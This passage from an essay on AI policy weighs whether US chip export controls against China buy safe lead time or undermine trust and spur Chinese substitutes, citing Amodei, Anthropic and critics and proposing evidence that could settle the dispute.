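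This is a good argument, but it supports a different policy from the one Amodei proposes. Chips are a reward for good behavior only if a country that behaves well can buy them. Amodei would keep the controls even while coordinating with China, so China would have no way to earn relief from them. The conditional threat that Goldstein and Salib propose is closer to what enforcement requires.

### The strongest case against

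Critics think denial damages the trust an agreement would need. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if it becomes convinced that a race is under way.

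Denying chips is not the same as racing, and a country that also slowed down in earnest at home would send a more mixed message. But China can see the controls now, while the slowdown is mostly a proposal. Bauschard, who teaches debate and agrees that the United States must keep up with China, worries that an overwhelming American lead could do worse than damage trust, by making China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

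Amodei replied in 2025 that there was little trust to lose. He described relations between the two countries as "Hobbesian international anarchy" and understood that China had shown little interest when American officials tried to discuss AI safety. His reply is weaker now that the governments have a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. But they set these up while most of the chip controls were in force, so the controls have evidently not made all cooperation impossible.

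The other main objection is that denial speeds up the development of substitutes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings analysis which found that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. The paper mainly criticizes people who would drop safety rules to stay ahead, arguing that they accept permanent risks for a temporary benefit. Amodei instead wants to use a lead to slow down safely, but that lead would also be temporary.

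Anthropic answers that China was already spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also argues that better methods do not make up for the shortage, because finding them takes experiments that need chips. Amodei accepted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to come by 2030.

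That is a fair answer if the purpose is to be ahead for a few years. It gives much less support to the claim that chips can enforce an agreement, because the agreement would have to last well beyond 2030. Once China can make enough good chips of its own, the threat to withhold American ones will not make it comply. If the United States wants to bargain with chips, it has a reason to start while China still needs them.

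Some people doubt that the United States needs a bigger lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power and argues that safety measures would not make it lose the race. Anthropic would reply that the gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. But if a tenfold advantage in computing power has not led American companies to slow down, a larger one might not either.

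### What would tell the two sides apart

The two camps make different predictions, and some of them can be checked.

If the lead-time argument is right, American developers should become more careful as China falls further behind. The best measure would be how long a company waits between finishing a model and using it to build the next one, because waiting delays the company's research as well as its sales. If the lead grew from seven months to fourteen and the wait stayed the same, the controls would have given companies extra time that they didn't use. A longer wait would be encouraging, but it could also result from a new law or a frightening accident, so researchers would need to check whether it came after the lead had widened and whether companies gave the lead as a reason.

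The dispute over trust is about how China responds to tighter controls. Anthropic expects a larger American advantage to make talks more productive, while critics expect China to cooperate less. In the only recent test, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI just as the rule on remote access took effect. This is evidence that new restrictions don't always end cooperation, but it is weak evidence because the agreement did not require China to give up anything it was building.

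An American offer to relax a particular chip control in return for inspected limits on large training runs would reveal more. If China accepted, the controls would have proved useful in bargaining. If China refused, but accepted similar limits after the United States tightened the controls, Anthropic's view would look much stronger. If it refused both times, that would suggest either that the controls had damaged trust too much or that China had never been willing to slow down, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

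Some evidence should arrive sooner. The remote-access rule's grace period ends in mid-February 2027. If officials enforce that deadline strictly, the next few releases from Chinese and American laboratories should show whether the gap is widening and whether anyone in the United States is using the extra time.
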